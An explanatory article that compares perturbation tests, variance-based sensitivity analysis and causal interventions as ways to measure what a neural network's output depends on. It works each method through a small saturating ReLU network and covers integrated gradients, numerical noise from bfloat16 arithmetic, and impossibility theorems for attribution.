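# Perturbation, sensitivity and causal analysis: three ways to test what a neural network's output depends on

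## Three questions about what an output depends on

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of small calculations. The input numbers may be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, or a numerical code for each word in a sentence. The output may be scores for "cat" and "dog", or a probability for every word that could come next. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal constants, billions of them in the larger systems, until the outputs fit a set of examples. Anyone who has the constants can run the network, but almost nobody can work out from them which parts of an input a given output depends on, so tests are needed to find out.

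"Depends on" has at least three meanings here, each with its own tests. In a perturbation test, a researcher changes one value and measures the output before and after. In a sensitivity analysis, the researcher lets the inputs vary across a population and calculates how much of the output's variation is associated with each input. In a causal analysis, the researcher models the network as a system of causes and effects and intervenes on it. The calculations can look nearly identical, but their answers can differ for the same value in the same network.

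### From inputs to output

Most networks compute in layers. For the simplest kind, the multilayer perceptron, Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, writes the whole computation as one repeated step:

a₀ = x, and then aₖ = σ(Wₖaₖ₋₁ + bₖ) for each layer k

Here x is the input and aₖ is the list of values in layer k. To compute each value in a layer, the network multiplies every value in the previous layer by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a function σ. The table Wₖ holds the weights for layer k, and the list bₖ holds the biases. The last layer's values are the output, and the intermediate values are called activations. After training, the weights and biases are fixed, but the activations still depend on the input.

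A popular choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function like this between them, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and much of the disagreement between tests would disappear.

One network small enough to check by hand will go through every test below:

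h = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

y = 1 − h

In one line, that is y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). It has two inputs, one internal activation h and one output y. When each input is 0 or 1, there are four cases:

| x₁ | x₂ | h | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On these inputs the network computes "x₁ or x₂". Given 0.3 and 0.2 it returns 0.5, and in general y equals x₁ + x₂ until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. This flattening is called saturation. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use the one-input version, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), to test attribution methods, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) includes a two-input network that saturates in much the same way.

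### What each question needs

The perturbation question is whether changing a particular value on a particular input changes the output. To answer it, the researcher must first decide how large a step to take and what to replace the old value with. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that it makes no sense to ask how far an input is responsible for an output without specifying what the input should be instead. A pixel might be replaced with black, the average grey of the photograph, or the matching pixel from another photograph. The network's weights give no reason to prefer any of these. Sundararajan and colleagues call the replacement a baseline, and they regard the all-black image as the natural one for object recognition. As the step shrinks towards zero, the change in output divided by the step approaches the gradient,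 the output's rate of change at that point.

The sensitivity question is how much of the output's variation goes with this value over these inputs. It needs a distribution, meaning a statement of which inputs occur and how often. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Position Paper*, describe the change this makes. A local analysis investigates a single location in the space of inputs, whereas a global one treats inputs and output as random quantities and varies the inputs together. For the small network above, somebody has to say how often x₁ equals 1, and whether x₁ and x₂ tend to equal 1 on the same occasions. The weights contain no such information. Two hospitals could run the same network on different patients and get different sensitivities, both of them correct. (The usual yardstick is variance, and an input's index is its share of the total.)

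The causal question is whether this value is a cause of the output in a stated structure. The structure consists of a graph, which records what depends directly on what, and a set of interventions that the researcher allows. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, makes the choice of interventions part of the claim. In one family of experiments, researchers swap parts of a network's internal state on one input for the corresponding parts on another, then check whether a simpler model of the network responds to the matching swap in the same way. Asiaee's version chooses at random whether to swap each part. The test of the simpler model is mild if each part has a 10% chance of being swapped, and much more severe at 50%. A score such as 0.95 therefore means little unless the researcher states which inputs and swaps were averaged.

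### The word "sensitivity"

The word "sensitivity" has different meanings in neighbouring fields, which can mislead anyone who reads across them. In much of engineering and machine learning, it means the gradient of an output with respect to an input. Sundararajan and colleagues use it for a two-part requirement on attribution methods. If an input and its baseline differ in a single feature and the network's predictions for them differ, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. If the function does not depend on a variable, that variable must receive zero attribution. Janzing and colleagues use "sensitivity" for only the second part, which is roughly the converse of the first.

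A statistician may use "sensitivity" to mean the power of a test, the chance that it detects a real effect. In epidemiology and economics, a sensitivity analysis often checks how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to overturn a causal conclusion. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audit published causal claims about network internals and use the word in a related way, asking authors to state how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

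Scholbeck and colleagues define sensitivity analysis even more broadly, as the study of how a model's inputs influence its output, and argue that all of interpretable machine learning is a form of it. This is a useful historical correction, since machine learning researchers have reinvented several older techniques under new names, but the definition is too broad to separate the three questions. Below, sensitivity always means the share of the output's variation that is associated with an input over a stated distribution. Gradient means the rate of change at one point, and perturbation means a chosen change to one value.

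### Structural causal models and the do-operator

Most work on causes inside networks uses a formalism that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, the structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as a combination of four things:

- a set U of background variables, whose values come from outside the model;
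- a set V of variables inside the model;
- for each variable in V, a function that computes it from its direct causes;
- a probability distribution over U.

Arrows from each direct cause to its effect make up the causal graph.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable X to a value x regardless of its usual causes. Formally, the researcher replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged.

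An example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how this differs from observing X = x. Let X be the sum of two dice and Y their difference. If we see that X is 2, both dice must have landed on 1, so Y is 0. Now suppose that the person announcing the sum says "2" whatever the dice show. This is do(X = 2), and the probability that Y is 0 remains 1/6. X and Y are related because both depend on the same dice, but X has no effect on Y.

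As Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Network Attributions*, translating a network into these terms is trivial. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write in *The Hydra Effect* that "the compute graph is the causal graph". The input data are U, the activations and output are V, and the layers supply the functions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also includes the distribution of inputs in the causal model, so a causal query always concerns both the network and the inputs it runs on. Under this translation, setting a neuron to zero is an intervention, and so is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another.

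There is one wrinkle. Interventions act on variables inside the model, and in this translation the network's input sits outside it. Janzing and colleagues get round the problem by keeping two versions of every input: the true feature of some object in the world, and the number that somebody plugs into the algorithm. Ordinarily the two are equal, and an intervention cuts the link between them. With x̃₁ and x̃₂ for the true features, the small network becomes

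x₁ := x̃₁

x₂ := x̃₂

h := ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

y := 1 − h

and do(x₁ = 0) replaces the top line with x₁ := 0.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Pearl sorts questions about such a model into three levels, roughly seeing, doing and imagining. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate all three with an invented population of patients. A drug helps patients who are naturally resistant to a disease and harms everyone else. Doctors mostly prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant patients develop.

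Association is about which things occur together. Of the patients who took the drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. Intervention is about what happens when someone sets a value. If officials gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, and if they withheld it from everyone, 40% would. A counterfactual is about what would have happened if something had been different. Of the patients who did not take the drug and died, about 2% would have lived had they taken it.

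The drug appears to save lives in the records, but giving it to everyone would kill people. We couldn't learn this from any number of records alone, because different mechanisms could have produced the same records and the opposite result under that policy. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that, for almost all structural causal models, data from one level don't determine the answers at higher levels.

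Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the levels to language models, using refusal of harmful requests as their example. The association is that certain activations predict whether the model will refuse. The intervention effect is that overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses across the tested prompts. The counterfactual is that, on one prompt where the model complied, a different activation would have made it refuse. The researchers warn that people often have evidence of one kind but word their conclusion as another. For example, being able to predict refusal from a layer doesn't show that refusal depends on that layer.

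They also consider counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a plain deterministic network. A researcher can rerun the same input with one activation changed and observe the result, and Bareinboim and colleagues note that anyone who has the mechanisms themselves can compute any causal quantity. The doubt is more justified when the variable is a concept such as "harmfulness" rather than a number the network computes, because someone then has to establish which numbers the concept corresponds to and what should stay fixed while it changes.

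### What the known graph leaves open

All this invites an obvious objection. Causal inference is hard in medicine because nobody can see the mechanisms. In a network, as McGrath and colleagues remark, researchers know the causal model with complete certainty, down to the individual parameter, and can intervene as often as they please. Every perturbation is therefore already an intervention, and the causal question looks like the perturbation question in formal dress. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say nearly as much in symbols. They write the individual causal effect of setting input xᵢ to α, on an input u, as

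y with xᵢ = α on u, minus y on u

which is exactly what a perturbation test measures. If the inputs do not cause one another, dividing this by an ever smaller step yields the gradient. Bleher adds that interventions on individual neurons link each neuron to everything downstream of it, and so reproduce an architecture that the researcher had to begin with.

The objection is correct but narrow. An input with a path to the output is a cause of the output, unless the weights happen to cancel, and the path can be found without an experiment. But few people run these tests just to learn whether an input is a cause. They want to know how large the effect is, on which inputs it occurs, which path it takes through the network, and whether they can learn anything from it about the world outside the computer.

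The size of a causal effect depends on the choice of baseline, which the graph does not supply. Chattopadhyay and colleagues define the average causal effect of xᵢ = α as the expected output under do(xᵢ = α) minus a baseline. They compute the baseline by averaging that expected output over all the values xᵢ could be set to, treating every value in its range as equally likely because they lack better information. The choice of inputs matters just as much. Joshi and colleagues caution that an intervention that changes refusal on the tested prompts does not justify a claim about novel jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals.

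To distinguish the routes by which changing a value affects the output, McGrath and colleagues separate the total effect, which includes all the downstream consequences, from the direct effect, which is measured with all the other variables held at their original values. In their toy example, an internal value x equals the input u, and the output is x plus a backup term. The backup term is zero when x equals u, and equals u otherwise. If a researcher sets x to 0, the backup term becomes u, so the output stays at u and the total effect is zero. If the researcher also holds the backup term at zero, the output drops from u to 0, which is the direct effect. Both results are correct, but reporting only one would give a poor account of how the output is produced. The team also found that measures corresponding to the two effects disagreed in most layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters.

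Janzing and colleagues stress that when they call an algorithm's inputs causes of its output, they mean only within the technical system. In the world, the thing a network predicts can be a cause of the features it predicts from. For example, a network might estimate from a patient's temperature whether the patient has an infection. An infection can cause a fever, but typing in a lower temperature would change the network's estimate without changing the patient's condition.

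## Changing one input and measuring the output

The result of a perturbation test depends on how far the researcher moves the input, what replaces it, and whether several inputs move together. For example, the small network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) outputs 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), and the standard tests give different figures for how much x₁ and x₂ each contributed to the difference.

### Finite differences and gradients

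A finite difference is the change in the output divided by the change in one input:

[f(x₁ + s, x₂) − f(x₁, x₂)] / s

Here f is the network and s is the step. At (1, 1), a step of 0.1 in either direction gives a finite difference of 0, because the inputs add up to about 2 and the output is flat once their sum passes 1. Even a step of −1, which takes x₁ to 0, gives 0. The output falls only when x₁ goes below 0. A step of −2 takes x₁ to −1 and the output to 0, so the finite difference is 0.5. But if a network has only ever received zeros and ones, its output at −1 could be anything and would matter to few people.

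Step size also matters where the network isn't flat. At (0.3, 0.2) the output is 0.5, and any upward step in x₁ of 0.5 or less gives a finite difference of exactly 1. A step of 0.7 gives about 0.71, because the output rises by 0.5 and then stops rising. At (1, 0), where the slope meets the flat part, the finite difference is 0 for a small step up and 1 for a small step down.

As the step shrinks toward zero, the finite difference approaches the gradient, which software computes by multiplying the rates of change along the chain from output back to input. In the example, y changes by −1 for each unit of h, and the quantity inside the ReLU changes by −1 for each unit of x₁. The ReLU's slope is 1 when that quantity is positive and 0 when it is negative. At (1, 1) that quantity is −1, so the gradient with respect to x₁ is (−1) × 0 × (−1) = 0. The gradient with respect to x₂ is also 0. One backward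 pass gives the gradient for every input at once, whereas finite differences for a 100-by-100-pixel black-and-white image would need 10,000 extra runs.

The zero gradient is correct, since a tiny change to either input at (1, 1) does nothing, but it is a poor explanation of why the output is 1 and not 0. This is the saturation problem, which *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) raised against the methods then used to highlight important pixels, most of them variants of the gradient. Multiplying the gradient by the input, another common method, doesn't help. The product is a straight-line estimate of how much the output would change if the input were set to zero, and here it is 0 × 1 = 0.

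That product does answer a different question from the gradient alone, as Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) show in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* with a model of two investments:

C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra pound is much better spent on the second investment. But if someone has put £1,000 into the first and £10 into the second, the first contributes £1,050 to the total and the second only £100. Ancona and colleagues call gradients local and contributions global, although both describe a single input rather than a population of inputs.

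### Replacing an input with a baseline

Occlusion takes one large step, from the input's actual value to a baseline. Ancona and colleagues write the version with a baseline of zero as

effect of xᵢ = S(x) − S(x with xᵢ = 0)

where S is the output of interest. An early application to photographs moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position.

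In the small network, replacing x₁ with 0 gives the input (0, 1). The output is still 1, so the effect is 0. Replacing x₂ alone also has an effect of 0. Replacing both gives (0, 0), and the output drops to 0. Either input alone is enough to keep the output at 1, so a test that replaces one at a time fails to detect that the output depends on them.

One remedy is to remove inputs in groups, but there are too many possible groups to test them all. An image with 10,000 pixels has about 50 million pairs of pixels and far more triples. In practice, people occlude square patches. Ancona and colleagues found that the size of the patch strongly influences the result. In their example, the main subject of the photograph stood out only with the larger patches.

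The baseline can matter just as much. Suppose the researcher replaces each input with its average over the four cases, which is 0.5. At (0.5, 0.5) the inputs add up to 1 and the output is 1, so replacing both has no effect. The two inputs together then account for none of the output, whereas with a baseline of 0 they account for all of it. A baseline of 0 shows what would happen if both inputs were off, while a baseline of 0.5 shows what would happen in a half-on state that never occurs among the four cases. The second result seems less useful, but the average is a common default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists it alongside zeros, samples from the training data, blurred images and paraphrased sentences.

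A replacement can also produce an input unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a score may then drop because the network wasn't trained on such images, rather than because the replaced pixels were important.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues get round saturation by measuring the gradient all the way from the baseline to the input. For an input x and baseline x′, their method, integrated gradients, gives xᵢ the credit

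IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from baseline to input. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front is the total change in xᵢ along it.

With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the line consists of the points (α, α). The output there is 2α until α reaches 1/2, and 1 afterwards, so the gradient with respect to x₁ is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 1/2 and x₁ changes by 1, so its credit is 1/2. The same calculation gives x₂ a credit of 1/2. The two credits add up to 1, the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds for networks with smooth functions, and for ReLU networks unless the line runs along a corner where the gradient doesn't exist.

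In a real network, the integral must be approximated by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of its exact value, although a translation network needed up to 1,000. Completeness provides a check, because the credits should add up to a known number. In the small network, 10 points give each input 0.4 (if the software treats the ReLU's slope at its corner as 0), so the total is 0.8, which is too low. With 100 points, the total is 0.98.

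The check can't tell anyone whether the baseline was a good one. These are the exact credits at (1, 1) for three baselines:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three rows satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score close to zero and contains no signal, as a black image does. They don't consider a near-zero score enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero. With that image as the baseline, the credits would reflect the alteration. But with a black baseline, the formula gives no credit to pixels that are already black, even in a photograph of a black cat.

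The credit each input gets also depends on the path. If x₁ moves from 0 to 1 before x₂ does, x₁ gets all the credit, and in the opposite order x₂ does. The straight line gives each input 1/2, and Sundararajan and colleagues prove that it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to interchangeable inputs with equal values. Averaging over the possible orders, which is the idea behind Shapley values, also gives 1/2 each here. The two methods give different results for min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), where the straight line gives x₁ all the credit and the average over orders splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between these results is somewhat subjective.

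DeepLIFT, the method in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, needs only one backward pass. It replaces each ReLU's slope with the average slope between baseline and input. In the small network, the quantity inside the ReLU goes from 1 to −1 while h goes from 1 to 0, so the average slope is 1/2 and each input again gets 1/2. The shortcut has a cost, however. The formulas

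ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

always have the same output. At (3, 1), with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first formula but 2 and −1 for the second, so its answer depends on how somebody happened to write the function down.

### The noise floor

Finite differences and occlusion subtract one output from another. In the small network, any difference must come from the change in the input. But a large language model can give different outputs for the same prompt, even when the software always picks the highest-scoring next token (a word or piece of a word).

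The cause is rounding. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose values just above 1 are 1/128, or about 0.008, apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum is just big enough to round the total up to the next step. If 1 is added second, each small number is rounded away and the total is exactly 1. A graphics processor splits long sums into blocks, and how it splits them can depend on how many prompts it is processing at once. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) explains that a user's prompt may share a batch with other people's requests, so the number of those requests can change the user's result.

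Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured the effect in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* They ran fixed sequences of text through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and recorded its scores for the leading candidates for the next token. They ran each sequence alone, then alone again as a control, and finally in a batch of 32. The quantity of interest was the gap between the top two scores. Across 32,640 predictions, batching changed the gap and the preferred token as follows:

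| Number format | Smallest non-zero change in gap | Change exceeded in 0.1% of predictions | Preferred token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.000001 | 0.000055 | 0 |
| float16 | 0.0078 | 0.047 | 45 |
| bfloat16 | 0.0625 | 0.375 | 320 |

The control never changed a preferred token. These figures give a rough noise floor for perturbation tests on that model. If a researcher working in bfloat16 replaces 10,000 words one at a time, and the batch differs between the original and altered runs, about ten of the gaps should move by more than 0.375 for reasons unrelated to the words.

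Running the same prompt twice on the same set-up reveals no noise, because the arithmetic repeats exactly. Noise appears when the calculation changes, and a perturbation can change it. Deleting a word, for example, shortens the prompt, and the amount of noise can depend on length. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that with a batch of 32, batching altered about 55% of the gaps at a length of 256 tokens and none at 384. With a batch of 8 or 16, noise also appeared at 384.

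Measurements on larger models show similar noise, but they differ on its main cause. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) compares batches of 8 with single runs on 225 multiple-choice questions. The options' scores moved by a median of 0.25 and a maximum of 1.75, and five or six answers changed, depending on the method. By contrast, *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) finds that batch size barely matters for Qwen3-8B once the software uses the same low-level routines, and that switching routines produces the noise. A noise floor measured on somebody else's hardware is therefore of limited use.

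The problem gets worse when the model writes at length, because one changed token becomes part of the input for all the later ones. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In bfloat16, changing only the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs, and by the twentieth token 25% of the runs were on different tokens. In 32-bit arithmetic, no runs differed. Yuan and colleagues tested one reasoning model on a set of mathematics problems under 12 hardware and batch settings. More than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere across those settings in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit. Comparing scores on fixed text is much safer than comparing two generated essays.

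Perturbations that leave the input unchanged are a useful control. *QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026), which studies systems that chain several language-model calls together, has this control because some of its perturbations set a field to the value it already had. If the model samples its words at random, the comparison has to be statistical. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) describes one such test, which samples several responses to each prompt and checks whether responses to the altered prompt differ from the original responses by more than the original responses differ from each other.

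Rounding also limits how small a step can usefully be, because it may hide the effect of a very small one. A finite difference divides the change in output by the step, so an error of 0.06 in the output becomes an error of 6 in the slope when the step is 0.01. A larger step reduces this error but may miss a bend in the function.

### The impossibility theorems

People often read an attribution as a prediction about what would happen if an input changed slightly. For example, a bank's customer might take a positive attribution for income to mean that a higher income would improve the chance of a loan. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for an important class of methods, this reading is not guaranteed to be correct, even if the arithmetic is exact and the baseline sensible.

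The class consists of methods that are complete and linear. Completeness, in their more general form, means that the credits add up to the output at x minus the average output over the baseline, which may be one point or a whole distribution. Linearity applies when the network's output is a sum of separate functions, one per input:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each input must then get the credit that the method would give it if that input's function were the whole network. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, satisfy both conditions.

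They set the problem up as a hypothesis test. A user wants to distinguish two kinds of behaviour near x, say an output that rises with income and one that falls. The user sees only the attribution and may use any rule, including a coin toss, to decide between them. They score the rule on how often it is right about rising networks and how often it is right about falling ones, each taken at its worst over all networks of that kind. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 and 0.5, and always answering "rising" scores 1 and 0. The main theorem says that with a complete and linear method, the two scores can never add up to more than 1, so in the worst case the user does no better than guessing without the attribution.

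The proof works by altering the network far away from x. Take networks with a single input, a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, and suppose the user cares about behaviour between 0.8 and 1.2. Here are three networks, each made by joining the listed points with straight lines:

| Input | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 |
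| 1 (actual value) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

Near 1, the output of A rises, that of B falls and that of C stays constant. With only one input, completeness requires the credit to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, which is zero for all three. The difference is zero because each line's slope between 0 and 0.8 is set so that the output is 1 at the baseline.

The general proof uses the same method with more inputs. It fixes any behaviour near x and any desired credit, then adjusts the slope of a linear piece outside the neighbourhood until the average over the baseline produces that credit. The construction needs a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood, as a black image or a training set nearly always does. It also needs a family of networks that can represent such functions, and sufficiently large ReLU networks can represent any continuous piecewise linear function.

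Network A is the worrying case in practice, because its output changes even though the input gets zero credit. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a published analysis of clinical trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' risk, a conclusion those values alone don't support.

Bilodeau and colleagues give two answers to the objection that a worst case can be very rare and that training doesn't produce networks like these. The first is a calculation for a very simple family of functions, axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a bell curve. At x = 1, for a range of baselines, the credit and the gradient have opposite signs between a quarter and a half of the time.

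The second is a set of experiments on eight standard datasets. Five were tables, covering wine, credit, chess, E. coli proteins and abalone, and three were collections of small images. For each dataset, the researchers trained 10 networks from different random starting points and drew 20 test examples. To measure an input's actual effect, they made 20 copies of the example, varied that input across the copies by up to 10% of its spread in either direction, and ran the network on each. They then tested whether the attribution could predict if raising the input would raise the output, and if the output was unusually responsive to that input (in the top fifth).

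SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient and two other local methods did much better on some of the tables, though not reliably, and every method was close to guessing on the images. For integrated gradients, a baseline of each input's minimum generally beat a baseline of its average, but the user would have had no way to know this in advance. The image results may be less serious than they look, since the test changed one pixel at a time by at most a tenth of its range, and few people use an attribution map to predict the effect of such a small change. The table results are harder to dismiss, because an input there is something like an applicant's income, and people want to know the direction of its effect.

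The theorem shows that users cannot infer anything certain about behaviour near x from the fact that an attribution method satisfies completeness and linearity. Later accounts sometimes overstate this result. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both completeness and linearity.

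### Asking the network directly

The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is almost embarrassingly simple. If the question is what the network does near x, run it on many inputs near x. They prove a guarantee for the task of detecting whether an input has any effect within a distance δ. Assume that the output never changes faster than L per unit of input. An output that rises by ε somewhere must then also differ from its starting value over a stretch around that point, and random queries will eventually land there. With n queries the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

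1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, an input change of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For ten pixels where a watermark might be, a detection rate above 90% is estimated to take roughly 20,000 queries. This is feasible for ten pixels but infeasible for a whole photograph, so the user has to know in advance which few pixels to test. The proof against complete and linear methods still holds under the assumption about L, because the networks it uses can satisfy that assumption.

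The theorems don't cover every case. If the network is linear, every method in the experiments recovers its behaviour exactly. The gradient is not complete, so the main theorem doesn't apply to it, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a small enough change it perfectly distinguishes responsive inputs from unresponsive ones. How small the change must be depends on the network. At (1, 1) in the small network, the gradient of 0 is accurate until x₁ drops below 0, but at (0.9, 0.2) it fails as soon as x₁ has fallen by 0.1.

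An occlusion result also remains valid, because it describes only the change that was tested. At (1, 1), replacing x₁ with 0 and leaving x₂ alone keeps the output at 1. In causal terms, this is the effect of do(x₁ = 0) on that input. It doesn't mean that x₁ is unimportant, because the output would fall to 0 if x₂ were replaced as well, if the replacement value were −1, or if the same replacement were made at (1, 0). A perturbation supports a statement about one input, one change and one replacement value, and for a language model only if the effect is larger than the noise. Whether x₁ usually matters depends on how often inputs like (1, 0) occur.

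## Measuring sensitivity over a whole distribution of inputs

In the small network, changing x₁ from 1 to 0 lowers the output at (1, 0) but doesn't change it at (1, 1). How much x₁ matters overall therefore depends on how often each case occurs. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The output is then 1 three times in four, so its mean is 3/4 and its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 3/16. Variance-based sensitivity analysis divides that variance between the inputs. The mathematician Ilya Sobol gave the method its standard form around 1990, and its results are usually called Sobol indices.

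### Main effects and interactions

The first step is to write the function as a sum of pieces:

f(x₁, x₂) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

Here f₀ is the mean output. The main effect f₁(x₁) is how far the expected output moves from that mean once we know x₁, and f₂(x₂) is the same for x₂. The interaction f₁₂ is whatever remains. With more inputs, there is a term for every input, every pair, every triple and so on.

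If x₁ is 1, the output is certainly 1, which is 1/4 above the mean. If x₁ is 0, the output is 1 only half of the time, so the expected output is 1/4 below the mean. The full breakdown is:

| x₁ | x₂ | f₀ | f₁ | f₂ | f₁₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 | 1 |

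The two main effects and the interaction each have a variance of 1/16. These variances add up to 3/16, the variance of the output, because the three pieces are uncorrelated when the inputs are independent. If the inputs are dependent, the pieces can be correlated, and their variances may not add up to the output's variance.

Two indices summarise the result for an input xᵢ:

first-order index: Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

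total index: Tᵢ = E[Var(y | every input except xᵢ)] / Var(y)

E stands for an average, and the vertical bar means "given". The first-order index is the average share of the variance that would disappear if we learned xᵢ. The total index is the average share that would remain if we learned everything except xᵢ. In the example, each input has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3. The two total indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the full interaction.

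The indices change if the inputs come from a different population. For inputs that can be anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, the output's variance is 1/18 and the variance of the main effect of x₁ is 1/45, so the first-order index is 18/45, or 0.4. The same calculation for two kinds of biased coin gives the remaining rows:

| Each input is | First-order index | Interaction | Total index |
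|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, and 1 half of the time | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0 or 1, and 1 nine times in ten | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 0 or 1, and 1 one time in ten | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.53 |

The network has the same weights in every row. When both inputs are nearly always 1, the output falls only in the rare cases where both are 0, so knowing one input tells us little about the output and most of the variance is interaction. When both are nearly always 0, either one can raise the output alone, and there is almost no interaction. Nobody can check a reported index of 0.09 or 0.47 without knowing which population of inputs it was computed over.

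### Averaging squared perturbations

In a large network nobody can work out these averages by hand, but it is possible to estimate them by sampling. A popular estimator, which Michiel Jansen published in 1999, works as follows. The researcher draws N inputs from the population and calls them A, then draws another N and calls them B. For each input variable xᵢ, the researcher makes a third set Cᵢ by copying A and replacing only the values of xᵢ with those from B. The total index is then approximately

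Tᵢ ≈ (1/2N) Σⱼ [f(Aⱼ) − f(Cᵢⱼ)]² / V

where V is the variance of the outputs on A, and j runs over the N samples.

Aⱼ and Cᵢⱼ differ in a single value, so each bracket is an ordinary finite perturbation. The replacement value comes from the population rather than a fixed baseline such as zero. The factor of 1/2 is needed because the squared difference between two independent draws is, on average, twice the variance.

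We can check this on the small network with fair coins. A redrawn x₁ differs from the old one half of the time, and the difference changes the output only if x₂ is 0, which also happens half of the time. The squared change in output is therefore 1 in a quarter of the pairs and 0 in the rest, so its average is 1/4. Half of that is 1/8, and dividing by 3/16 gives 2/3, as before. Replacing x₁ at (1, 1) still has no effect, but the average also includes (1, 0) and (0, 0), where replacing x₁ can change the output.

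For the first-order index, the researcher compares B with Cᵢ, which share the value of xᵢ and differ in everything else:

Sᵢ ≈ {V − (1/2N) Σⱼ [f(Bⱼ) − f(Cᵢⱼ)]²} / V

For d input variables, all the indices together take N(d + 2) runs of the network.

Squaring the changes discards their sign, so a network that computed 1 − y would have exactly the same indices as one that computed y. A bank could therefore learn from an index that income accounts for much of the variation in its credit scores, but not whether a higher income raises or lowers them.

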